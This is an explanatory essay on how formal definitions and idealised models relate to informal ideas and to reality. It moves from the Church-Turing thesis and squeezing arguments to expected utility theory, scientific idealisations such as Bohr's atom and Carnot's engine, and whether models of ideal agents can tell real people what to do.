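The best example of a definition that captures an informal idea comes from the theory of computation. An effective method, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow with pencil and paper, without insight, to reach an answer in a finite number of steps. In the 1930s a "computer" was a clerk who did such work for a living, and in 1936 Alan Turing asked which features of the clerk's work were essential.

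The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reconstructs Turing's list. The clerk can tell apart only a finite number of symbols. She can see only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance and move her attention only a limited distance at a time. What she does next depends only on the symbols in view and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing then described a simple machine that reads and writes on a paper tape, and argued that it could do the work of any clerk who fits the list. For anyone who doubted that a machine could match states of mind, he added that the clerk could stop after every step and leave a note of instructions for the next one, so that the notes would replace her states of mind.

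This gives a conditional theorem that if the list is right, a Turing machine can compute whatever a clerk can. The Church–Turing thesis is the unconditional claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, and accepting it also requires accepting the list. Turing thought that all arguments for the thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The logician Kurt Gödel called Turing's analysis correct beyond any doubt, though he later objected that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its states may have no limit.

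Alonzo Church had independently proposed two other definitions, one based on recursion and one on repeated substitution of symbols. They look nothing like Turing's, yet all three pick out the same functions, as do the many definitions proposed since. This agreement is impressive, but the logician Georg Kreisel asked what "excludes the case of a systematic error". If several definitions are equivalent, they are either all right or all wrong. A class of functions can also look right for a while and turn out to be too small. Logicians once had some hope that the "primitive recursive" functions were all the ones a clerk could calculate, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside that class in 1928. Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis of the clerk.

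### Squeezing arguments

Kreisel also devised a kind of argument that could rule out a systematic error, and Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, note that it still plays a role in debates about logical validity. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out its general form. Take an informal concept I, and look for two exact concepts, S and N, such that:

1. whatever is S is certainly I, so S is sufficient;
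2. whatever is I is certainly N, so N is necessary;
3. whatever is N is S, and this is a mathematical theorem.

The three concepts then cover exactly the same things. Usually the third step is unavailable. For example, a man over seven feet is certainly tall, and a tall man is certainly over five feet, but many men are between those heights.

Kreisel's own case was validity, where I is being valid because of an argument's form. S is having a proof in a standard system of first-order logic, the logic of words like "not", "and", "all" and "some". Each rule of the system is plainly valid, so whatever it proves is valid. N is having no counterexample among the whole numbers. For instance, "all F are G, and some G are H, so some F are H" has a counterexample if F means "multiple of 4", G means "even" and H means "equal to 2". The premises are then true and the conclusion false, so the argument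 is not valid. The third step, that any first-order argument without a counterexample in the whole numbers has a proof, follows from the proof of a theorem of Gödel's.

Smith warns that the squeeze doesn't work on our unrefined idea of validity, which is too indefinite. That idea doesn't settle whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H2O" is valid, or whether a contradiction validly implies everything. We have to decide such questions first, and could reasonably decide them in more than one way. The squeeze then shows that the idea picks out one definite set of arguments even if we haven't made it fully exact.

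In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith applies the method to computability. A clerk can follow any Turing machine's program, so being computable by a Turing machine is sufficient for being computable. It is harder to find a necessary condition that nobody can dispute. Turing's tape is too rigid, because people who calculate by hand insert scratch pages and throw them away. Smith therefore allows the shape of the workspace to change. Only a minority still accepts that this proves the thesis. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* rejects the claimed proof and argues that the thesis is false, because human minds can easily go beyond what Turing machines compute.

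Two concepts can also cover the same things and still differ in meaning. Rescorla (2016), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing's work analyses the concept of computability. Turing machines operate on marks, so we need a code that pairs marks with numbers. With a contrived code, a trivial machine could "compute" a function that no clerk can. To exclude such codes, we have to require that the code be computable, but that requirement uses the concept we wanted to analyse. This matters less to someone holding two tickets, who needs to know which preferences are rational but doesn't need an analysis of the word "rational".

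### Does rational choice show the same agreement?

Different approaches to defining rational belief and choice converge to some extent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from lotteries and Savage from acts, and both arrived at expected utility. Dutch books and Savage's theorem both lead to the probability axioms. But Kreisel's worry that definitions which agree may share a mistake applies with more force here than it did to computability, since both sets of axioms for preferences include a form of independence, and both would be wrong if independence is.

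Computability also stays the same under changes to its definition. Turing machines that have several tapes or work in parallel compute the same functions as standard ones. But changes to the axioms of rational choice usually change which agents count as rational. Aumann drops the requirement that agents rank every pair of options, so he admits many agents whom von Neumann and Morgenstern exclude. Similarly, some theories of belief allow credences in rain and in no rain that add up to less than 1.

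We can also try a squeeze on rational preference. Let S be the condition that an agent satisfies all four axioms, and let N be the condition that her preferences are transitive and she never prefers a plainly worse lottery. A lottery is plainly worse than another if the other gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of prize and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose an optimist values a lottery by the average utility of the better of two draws from it, although she will get only one draw. Like the traveller, she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Two draws from that lottery have a 15/16 chance of including Cardiff, so Bangkok's utility for her is about 0.94. Two draws from ticket X have a 64% chance of including Bangkok, which is worth 0.60 to her. Two draws from ticket Y have a 58% chance of including Cardiff, which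 is worth 0.58, so she prefers X.

The optimist's preferences are transitive, and she never chooses a plainly worse lottery, yet she violates independence. She meets N but not S, so the third step is false. A defender of expected utility could add independence to N, but would then have to show that independence is certainly necessary, which was the point in dispute. Many people will think the optimist is being silly, but it is harder to say this of someone who values lotteries by the worse of two draws, because that looks like caution.

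S also has a problem, because a man who maximises expected utility but wants nothing except his own pain satisfies every axiom. He counts as rational only if we first restrict "rational" to mean having consistent preferences, which is the kind of preliminary tidying that Smith describes. We could instead take the rational choice to be the one that leaves people best off. Some disputes between rival decision theories arise because people have tidied the idea in different ways.

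### Reflective equilibrium

When no squeeze is available, most decision theorists use a method that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in 1955 for the rules of logic. We change a rule if it leads to an inference that we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule that we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the method to justice in 1971 and called the state in which rules and verdicts fit together *reflective equilibrium*. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, favour treating norms of choice much like norms in ethics, which includes checking them against considered intuitions about cases.

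Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The trip and the saving are the same in both cases, and someone who notices this will probably change one of the decisions. But people who can't rank literacy against longer lives, even after reflection, have a reason to drop the completeness axiom instead of revising their judgement.

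Critics reply that this only makes existing opinions consistent, so if we start with prejudices, we may end with them too. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued this in 1980 using the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads a coin is more likely to land tails. Many people accept this both as a general principle and in particular cases, so their judgements already agree with each other, but that doesn't justify them.

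Rawls's later answer was to widen the equilibrium to include rival principles, the arguments for them, and whatever else we know. This deals with the gambler, because anyone can toss a coin a thousand times and count what follows a run of heads. It helps less with the independence axiom, which no such count can test, so the charge has some force there. It has more force when the people reflecting are experts. Someone who has taught the axiom for twenty years is likely to find the choices it requires natural, and that reaction is then weak evidence for the axiom.

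### Does a representation theorem reveal what an agent wants?

Many writers take the utilities and probabilities in Savage's theorem to be the agent's actual desires and degrees of belief. If they are right, the theorem makes two rather obscure notions exact and ties them to behaviour.

Meacham and Weisberg object that representing something in a certain way doesn't make it so. For example, we can represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same numbers as before, but they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

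The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that we don't even have to describe a person's beliefs as probabilities. Suppose Savage's theorem gives someone credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. We could instead describe her strength of belief on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1. Her beliefs are then 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, but the strength of her belief that it will either rain or not is 10, which violates the addition axiom. To get her preferences back, we say that she subtracts 1 from each strength of belief and divides by 9 before multiplying by utility and adding up the results. This rule is clumsier than maximising expected utility, but it ranks every act the same way, so no choice she makes could be evidence for one description over the other.

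The two scales in this example plausibly differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but Meacham and Weisberg give another example in which p becomes 1/(1 − p) − 2. Credences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 turn into 0, 8 and 98, so the smaller gap becomes the larger. Zynda accepted the consequence that only the order of someone's beliefs is real. It would then make sense to say that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that they think it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg find this unacceptable. We readily stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but hesitate between Bush being one and Dick Cheney being one, and the obvious explanation is that our confidence differs much more in the first case.

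A defender could treat the link between the theorem and the mind as a psychological hypothesis, but then it must fit the evidence. People regularly violate the axioms, and Meacham and Weisberg cite several theories that predict people's choices better than expected utility does. The defender might instead claim that the numbers would describe us if we did satisfy the axioms. Nobody has evidence for or against this claim, because nobody has observed people who satisfy them.

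The alternative is to define credence and utility as whatever the theorem delivers, and offer the definition as an explication. Meacham and Weisberg judge it by Carnap's criteria and find it exact and simple, but not similar enough to the ordinary concept, since anyone who breaks an axiom has no utilities under it, although such people plainly want things. The definition is also of little use for giving advice, because anyone who has utilities in this sense already maximises them.

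The same gap weakens a common argument for maximising expected utility. The argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that if they do, we can be represented as maximising expected utility, so we ought to maximise it. The premises show only that we ought to be *representable* that way. Suppose Jones most wants, all things considered, to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If his preferences are those a puritan might have, they can satisfy every axiom, and the argument gives him no reason to drink the whisky.

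Economists often reply that utility, as they use the term, is a summary of preferences and not a state of mind. When they call someone an expected utility maximiser, they mean that her preferences obey the axioms. On this view, Zynda's scales are harmless alternative summaries, and Holmes's choices give him the same utilities after the blow as before. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem then adds nothing to the case for the axioms, since we have to accept them before we can use it. They are right, but the theorem still helps us work out what the axioms require, as it did when the traveller had to choose between two new tickets.

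The summary view has more trouble with explanation. Dekel and Lipman (2021) take prediction and understanding to be the goals of descriptive economic theory. A summary of past choices can help predict new ones. But if Holmes's high utility for Adler's safety is just a record of his tendency to protect her, it can't be the reason he protects her.

In a third approach, Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives norms of choice from dominance, roughly the principle that we should prefer an option that is better however things turn out. This avoids having to infer probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, but it leaves open what those numbers measure. Meacham and Weisberg think that psychologists will have to find that out, and they allow that credences and utilities may turn out not to be viable notions.

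## How does science judge models of things that do not exist?

A frictionless plane and an agent whose preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are both idealisations, meaning deliberate falsehoods or simplifications in a model. Nobody has come across either one, but physics students use the plane to work out how fast a sledge will go, and the answer is often close. Scientists and philosophers disagree about when an idealisation is acceptable. Expected utility theory, as a description of behaviour, does better by some of their standards than by others.

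### Kinds of idealisation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes two kinds of idealisation. In *Aristotelian* idealisation, the modeller leaves out whatever she thinks doesn't matter. A model that gives only the planets' positions over time omits their chemistry, but it need not misdescribe them. In *Galilean* idealisation, she deliberately distorts the subject, for example by assuming that ice has no friction or that traders know everything. Most models of choice do both, leaving out the shopper's mood and assuming that her preferences are complete.

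In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg (not the Weisberg who wrote with Meacham) looks instead at what the modeller intends. Galilean idealisers distort for convenience and intend to remove the distortion when they can, while minimalist idealisers intend to keep it because they want a model that contains only the factors that matter most. Weather forecasters take a third approach, running several incompatible models side by side with no plan to merge them.

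The Ising model of a magnet, a standard minimal model, is a grid of arrows that point up or down and interact with their neighbours. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, recount that physicists at first thought it irrelevant to real magnets. They took it seriously in the 1960s, when it began to fit measurements of gases near the critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. For the number that describes how pressure varies with volume there, older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model about 5.2, while experiments gave about 4.2. The Ising model's figure was only slightly closer, but later refinements of the model and the experiments narrowed the gap.

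How we should judge a model of an ideal agent depends on which kind of idealisation she is. If she is a Galilean idealisation, economists should be able to get better predictions by gradually making her more human. If she is a minimal model, they need evidence that the features they kept, such as a stable ranking of options, cause the behaviour they want to explain.

### Removing a distortion step by step

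Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom shows what a successful correction looks like. In the model, hydrogen's single electron circles the nucleus and emits light when it drops to a lower orbit. Bohr assumed that the nucleus stays still, as if it had infinite mass. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons works the same way, but its nucleus has twice the charge. The Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of the wavelengths, grows with the square of the charge, so the model predicted that it would be exactly 4 times as large for helium as for hydrogen. According to AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016.

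A real nucleus has finite mass, so it and the electron both circle their centre of mass. To allow for this, Bohr replaced the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the correction multiplies hydrogen's constant by 1836/1837. Helium's nucleus is about 7,294 times as heavy as an electron, so its constant is multiplied by 7294/7295. The predicted ratio of helium's constant to hydrogen's rises from 4 to 4.00163, which agrees with Fowler's measurements.

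Ordinary mechanics determined the size of Bohr's correction, so he did not choose it to fit the gap. The correction also led to new results. Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, relates that Fowler used the corrected formula to calculate that the hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, give or take 12. The formula also implied that two isotopes of an element should have slightly different spectra, and this prediction guided the discovery of heavy hydrogen in 1932.

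In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld removed another distortion from Bohr's model, which had applied Newton's mechanics to an electron moving fast enough for relativity to make a small difference. With relativity included, the model explained why some spectral lines that appear single are really close groups. The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that successes of this kind are a reason to think a model is at least partly true. But Bohr and Sommerfeld's electrons still travelled in definite orbits, and physicists abandoned the model for quantum mechanics when disagreements with experiment persisted through every refinement.

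Some philosophers think this standard asks too much, because scientists never have a complete description with every distortion removed. Luo and Chua reply that it is enough to compare a model with a less idealised one and find the conditions in which they nearly agree. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as having no size and no attraction for each other. Van der Waals added constants for attraction (a) and size (b), giving (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT. The simpler law works well at low pressure and high temperature, where a and b make little difference.

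Even the law's failures are informative. Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, treats such a model as a standard of comparison. The ratio PV/nRT is always 1 for an ideal gas. For nitrogen at room temperature and moderate pressure it is close to 1, but at 173 K it falls well below, because the molecules attract each other. (This is a standard only for the investigator. Nobody blames the nitrogen.)

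Psychologists have treated expected utility theory similarly. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a theory in which people weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. For their typical subject, a 1% chance of a gain had a weight of about 5.5%. If the weights equal the probabilities and people care about final wealth rather than gains and losses, the theory becomes expected utility theory. So the Galilean reading has had some success. But the weights change with the setting, while van der Waals's constants for nitrogen work in any container. For example, people who learn the odds by trying an option repeatedly often act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

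### The Carnot engine

Correcting Bohr's atom made it more like a real one. The engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824 is useful even to engineers who never correct it, because no real engine can be more efficient. It consists of a gas in a cylinder, a hot body and a cold body, and it repeats four steps:

1. The gas touches the hot body and expands at constant temperature, taking in heat and pushing a piston.
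2. Insulated from both bodies, it expands further and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. It touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and gives up heat at constant temperature.
4. Insulated again, it warms under further compression until it is back where it started.

The gas does more work as it expands than compressing it requires. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) states the principle that the ratio of work to heat depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms, the fraction of absorbed heat that the engine turns into work is 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the absolute temperatures of the cold and hot bodies. Between 600 K and 300 K, the fraction is one half.

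The proof that no engine working between the same two temperatures is more efficient than a Carnot engine needs a physical premise. Goshen College's *Irreversible processes* uses Rudolf Clausius's version of the second law of thermodynamics, under which no device that works in a cycle can have, as its only effect, the transfer of heat from a cooler body to a hotter one. An engine that turned 60% of its heat into work between 600 K and 300 K would make it possible to break this law. From 100 joules of heat, it would make 60 joules of work and pass 40 joules to the cold body. That work could run a Carnot engine backwards, as a heat pump, which would take 60 joules from the cold body and deliver 120 to the hot one. Together, the two engines would move 20 joules from the cold body to the hot one and change nothing else.

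Nobody can build a Carnot engine, because its gas would have to absorb heat from a body at exactly the same temperature, and heat flows only when temperatures differ. Norton (2016) argues in *The Impossible Process* that the usual descriptions of reversible processes are contradictory, because they require a gas to be in equilibrium and to change at the same time. He reads "reversible process" as a label for a set of real processes, none of them in equilibrium.

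The proof still works if the heat pump is imperfect. Suppose the inventor's engine drives a slightly wasteful pump that takes 58 joules from the cold body and delivers 118 to the hot one. Together they would still move a net 18 joules from cold to hot. We can rule out any engine that beats the limit, however slightly, as long as real machines can come close enough to that limit.

Carnot's result was so useful for two reasons. It limits every engine that works between two temperatures, including those not yet invented, so an engineer doesn't have to ask whether her engine resembles Carnot's. And anyone can measure the quantities in it, even on a bad engine. Carnot was also somewhat lucky to get the right result, since he believed that heat was a fluid that the engine never used up, and Clausius later had to repair the argument.

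Some theorems about ideal agents have both features. Suppose an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and someone guesses the colour of each ball before she draws it and puts it back. No guesser, human or mechanical, can expect to be right more than 70% of the time, and always guessing red achieves this. People in such experiments often guess red about 70% of the time, which makes them right on about 58% of draws (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The 70% limit applies even to people who have never heard of probability, and anyone can check it by counting the balls.

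The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by contrast, describes agents who satisfy the axioms and sets no limit on what anyone else can do. There is also no independent instrument for measuring utility, and the theorem's own method works only on agents who obey the axioms, at least roughly. The Dutch book theorem comes closer to setting a limit, because it covers everyone who violates the probability axioms, but only if somebody takes the bets.

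The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further condition, due to Ronald Laymon, for learning about real systems from an ideal limit. As a system gets closer to the ideal, its behaviour must get closer to ideal behaviour. Engines meet this condition fairly well, since less friction means less waste, but people may not. For example, a shopkeeper who overestimates her chances of success but is also too timid may invest about as much as an ideal agent would. If she corrects only her overconfidence, she will invest too little. Carnot's engine is therefore a good precedent for theorems that set limits on performance in a well-defined task, but a weak one for using the expected utility axioms to describe people.

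### Friedman and the billiard player

Economists have often defended those axioms in another way. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He gave the examples of leaves, which are arranged on a tree roughly as if each one had sought the most sunlight, and of an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had calculated the angles. Friedman and Savage had used the billiard player in 1948 to defend expected utility theory.

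This standard judges the theory by whether people choose as it predicts. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014), in *Introduction*, write that economists and psychologists have gathered persuasive evidence against the standard theory as a description of human decisions. Such evidence comes from ordinary markets as well as from laboratory choices like Allais's. Justin Sydnor studied home insurance in the United States and found that typical customers paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than one in twenty made a claim in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average. Expected utility theory can explain this only by assuming that the customers were implausibly afraid of risk.

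In an article that Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues summarise, the philosopher Don Ross defends economists by arguing that they study markets, not individual decisions. Individual mistakes may cancel out in a market, but they won't if most people make the same one. For example, insurers can keep selling low deductibles at four times their average cost because so many customers want them.

Friedman's critics also reject the standard itself. Daniel Hausman compares it to buying a used car after a road test and refusing to look under the hood. The road test is good evidence that the car runs well, but the buyer also needs to know how it will run next year, on other roads. Similarly, when economists want to use a theory after a change in the law, its past predictions are a poor guide. Jon Elster, as Encyclopedia.pub reports, adds that rational-choice theory offers no mechanism that would lead people,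 without intending it, to the choices a perfectly rational agent would calculate. It also lacks the precise predictions that might make up for this. Friedman did have a mechanism for firms, since those that fail to maximise profits tend to go bankrupt, but households rarely go bankrupt from choosing the wrong deductible.

Alan Musgrave thought Friedman had failed to distinguish three things an economist might mean by an assumption. She might mean that a factor's effect is too small to matter, that the theory applies only where the factor is absent, or that she is ignoring the factor for now and will add it later. Observation bears on each differently. If "people maximise expected utility" means that departures from it are negligible, the insurance data refute it for deductibles. If it means that the theory applies only where people do maximise expected utility, someone has to find those cases.

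### Does it help if several false models agree?

The ecologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that if several models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of the falsehoods. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call comparing models in this way robustness analysis.

A well-known example is the simplest model of predators and prey, in which the number of prey x changes at the rate rx − axy and the number of predators y at the rate baxy − my. The growth rate of the prey is r, the death rate of the predators is m, a describes how often predators catch prey, and b describes how much they gain from it. Both populations are steady when x = m/(ab) and y = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. Ecologists get the same result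 from many models that add complications such as limited food for the prey.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If we knew one of the models was true, any result they all share would have to be true. But we usually know that all of them are false, and they may agree because they share a false assumption. Kreisel had the same worry about equivalent definitions of computability.

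Weisberg concedes much of this. In his view, robustness analysis identifies the mechanism that produces a result, and supports the claim that if this mechanism is present and nothing interferes, the result will follow. Field observations then have to show whether the mechanism is present. This seems right, and it makes robustness analysis a way of finding out what to test.

In models of choice, the obvious assumption to vary is the independence axiom. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of a flood, and insurance costs 10 cents for each dollar of cover, a fair price. A cautious expected-utility maximiser, for whom each extra dollar matters less the richer she is, will insure the whole loss. So will a pessimist who violates independence by valuing a lottery by the worse of two draws. If the price rises to 15 cents, the expected-utility maximiser will leave part of the loss uninsured, but the pessimist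 will still insure all of it, because the chance of at least one flood in two draws is 19%. The prediction that cautious people insure fully at a fair price is therefore robust, but the prediction that they buy less cover when the price rises depends on independence. Sydnor's customers were more cautious than either model suggests. With a 5% chance of a claim, a pessimist who otherwise valued money dollar for dollar would pay only about $49 for $500 of extra cover.

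### Purposes, credible worlds and analogies

Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works on climate models, thinks we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on the user and the circumstances as well as on what is being modelled, since a very accurate model is no use to a forecaster who can't run it before the storm arrives. Luo and Chua give the example of a stick figure, which is good enough for studying how arms and legs swing but useless for studying facial expressions. Parker wants evidence that the model performs well at its intended purpose. Expected utility theory seems adequate for explaining why cautious people buy insurance at all, but inadequate for predicting their deductibles. An economist should name the purpose before she sees the data, because it is easy to find some purpose afterwards that a failed model would have served.

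Robert Sugden noticed that many admired economic models are not tied to specific predictions. In George Akerlof's model of used cars, for example, owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are evenly spread from $0 to $2,000, and buyers would value each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $1,000. These cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

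No real market is like this. Sugden argued in 2000 that we learn from such a model as we might learn about one city from several others. The model is a *credible world*, one that could be real given what we know about how people and markets work, much as the events of a realistic novel could have happened. If hidden defects ruin trade in the model, they may also ruin it in real markets. Sugden asks mostly for a judgement that the model is credible, together with real cases that it resembles. Akerlof's buyers are easy to believe in, because they need to notice only that owners of good cars keep them. A buyer with exact utilities for every conceivable lottery is much less credible. But credibility is a weak test, because a model, like a novel, can be convincing about things that never happen.

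In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014), Itzhak Gilboa and three co-authors go further and suggest that economists often use a model as one more case to reason from, alongside historical episodes and experiments, rather than as a general rule. This would explain why economists keep models whose assumptions they know to be false. On this view, choices like those in the Allais paradox don't refute expected utility theory, and show only that some situations are unlike the model. But the theory then makes no definite prediction about a new situation until someone judges how similar it is to the model. An insurer deciding which deductibles to offer would still need data on what households choose.

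## What can a model of an ideal agent tell real agents to do?

Sydnor's insurance customers paid about $100 a year for extra cover that would return less than $25 on average. Expected utility theory predicts such choices badly, but a financial adviser might still use it to tell a customer to take the higher deductible. The theory describes someone who can rank any two options and has an exact utility for each. The customer can't do this, so why should she care what such a person would choose?

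Calling a model's agent ideal doesn't establish what real agents should do. Machiavelli described how an ideal prince would behave, but as Beck and Jahn remark, his description gives nobody a reason to behave that way.

### Norms and conveniences

In 2013 the philosopher Mark Colyvan argued that many supposed norms of rationality are idealisations that keep a theory manageable. Engineers assume that water can't be compressed because this simplifies their equations, even though water is slightly compressible. In the same way, a theorist can give an agent exact credences to simplify a theory, without criticising people whose credences are vague.

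Of the four axioms of expected utility theory, Beck and Jahn count transitivity as a norm and continuity as a convenience, since continuity requires implausibly fine distinctions between lotteries. They think completeness is usually a convenience too, because two options may be so different that neither is better and they aren't equal either, and nobody has a reason to form a preference that misrepresents them. They leave the status of independence open. Even if it isn't a norm, it allows theorists to compare differences between utilities and not just their order.

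If they are right, the adviser can criticise a customer whose preferences are circular, but not one who simply can't rank two policies. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs all four axioms, so anyone who uses it to conclude that the customer ought to maximise expected utility is relying on axioms adopted for convenience as well as on norms.

### Models as arguments

Ordinary arguments also mix norms with facts. Beck and Jahn give the example that you ought to live healthily, you can't do so without regular exercise, and so you ought to exercise regularly. The second premise has to be true. If people could be healthy without exercise, the argument would give them no reason to exercise. A model of an ideal agent can't get its authority in the same way if it has norms like transitivity in place of the first premise and conveniences like continuity in place of the second, because continuity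 is false of most people.

One could still defend continuity as close enough to the truth, but Beck and Jahn reply that this depends on what the model is for. If the model is for giving advice, continuity is close enough if assuming it doesn't make the advice wrong. It seems we could check this only if we already knew which advice was right.

This reply is too pessimistic about some cases. With a 5% chance of a claim, the extra cover makes sense for an expected-utility maximiser only if losing $500 would be roughly twenty times as bad for her as losing $100. The adviser doesn't need the customer's exact utilities, because almost any plausible ones lead to the same recommendation. Even the pessimist who violates independence would pay only about $49 for that cover. The adviser can therefore show that the false precision is harmless here without assuming the answer. Beck and Jahn object to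 this kind of check that some of a model's recommendations are bound to change when we replace continuity with something else. That is true, but the customer needs only the recommendation about her deductible to stay the same. In closer decisions the recommendation may well depend on the false assumptions, and then their objection holds.

### Models as patterns in our judgements

Beck and Jahn prefer a different account. They first consider the idea that a model merely reproduces verdicts we can justify without it, and reject this idea because it would make the model unnecessary. *The Normative Impotence of Ideal Models* argues that ideal models are indeed unnecessary in theories of rational agency, and that the notion of objective norms they are meant to support is groundless.

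Beck and Jahn favour the view that a model extends justification from cases where we are sure to cases where we are not. They imagine a student of decision theory who finds that expected utility theory agrees with her considered judgements in many cases. She then faces a choice between treatments and has no firm view about it. The theory's recommendation fits the pattern of the judgements she has already justified, which gives her some reason to follow it. They think this reason is fairly weak. It also depends on her earlier judgements, so someone who disagreed with most of the theory's recommendations would get no guidance from it.

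This account explains why false assumptions do no harm. Continuity only has to help a few simple assumptions reproduce many sound verdicts, and it can do that without being true or a norm. In reflective equilibrium, by contrast, the principles themselves have to survive scrutiny.

In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) objects that Beck and Jahn give no reason to expect the pattern to continue. When a scientific model works in new cases, scientists can often explain its success by pointing to a stable mechanism that it captures. On Beck and Jahn's account, an opaque machine-learning system fitted to thousands of moral and practical verdicts would count as a successful model, even though nobody could explain why its next verdict was right or say when to trust it.

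In the flood insurance example, suppose the homeowner is confident that cautious people should insure fully at a fair price. The cautious expected-utility model and the pessimist's model both recommend full cover at that price, but if the price rises, only the first recommends buying less. Her settled judgement is consistent with both models. She could look for more cases, but if these don't help her choose between the models, she will have to ask whether independence is a genuine norm. Beck and Jahn list conflicts between models as an open question.

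### Modelling or bust

Roussos thinks that formal epistemologists, who study belief with logic and probability, should decide whether they are stating theories or building models. A theory in his sense consists of universal claims to be taken literally. Rosanna Keefe, a critic of modelling, holds her own account of vague language to this standard. She therefore can't dismiss an awkward implication as a side effect of the mathematics, a move Roussos calls the "Get Out of Jail Free" card of modelling.

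The usual probability theory of belief makes many false or implausible claims if we read it as a theory. People don't have an exact credence in every proposition. If we say that they ought to, we must also say that mathematicians were irrational to be unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. Roussos concludes that each assumption is either a norm, often an implausible one, or a falsehood that a theory should not contain.

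Modellers can use false assumptions, but they need what the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call a *key*. Like the key to a map, it specifies which features of the model carry over to the world. Suppose a philosopher thinks that people shouldn't be less confident of a conclusion than of a premise that they know implies it. She may use a model whose agents know every implication, because models of limited reasoners are complicated. This logical omniscience is a side effect, and her key should specify that it isn't a norm. She also can't use the model to study how people ought to reason about unproved theorems.

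A key can also give a false assumption a weaker meaning. Suppose a woman thinks rain is more likely than snow and snow more likely than hail, but has never compared rain with hail. Many philosophers read completeness as a test of whether she could fill in such gaps without contradicting herself. On this reading, we can trust the comparisons she has made but not the exact credences in the model, since more than one set of numbers may fit those comparisons.

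Roussos gives an example from voting of what can happen without a good key. If a third of voters rank three candidates in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1983 William Gehrlein found in simulations that such cycles become more likely as the electorate grows, which caused concern that democracy might be irrational. Yet cycles seem to be rare in practice. Gehrlein's result came from assuming that voters were equally likely to hold any possible ranking, an idealisation that nobody believed. Christian List later proved that suitable departures from this assumption, however slight, make the chance of a cycle shrink towards zero as the number of voters grows.

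Treating probabilism, the claim that credences ought to obey the probability axioms, as a model narrows its scope. It becomes a result about certain agents in certain conditions, and anyone who applies it more widely is making a conjecture. But a case outside that scope no longer refutes it. Keefe's distrust of modelling has some force here, because a modeller could answer every counterexample by adding an exclusion to the model's key. Modellers can prevent this by stating the exclusions beforehand, which is also how theorists are stopped from redescribing outcomes to rescue transitivity. Someone still has to decide which assumptions are norms, because the key only records that decision.

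### What makes a model normative, and what it must get right

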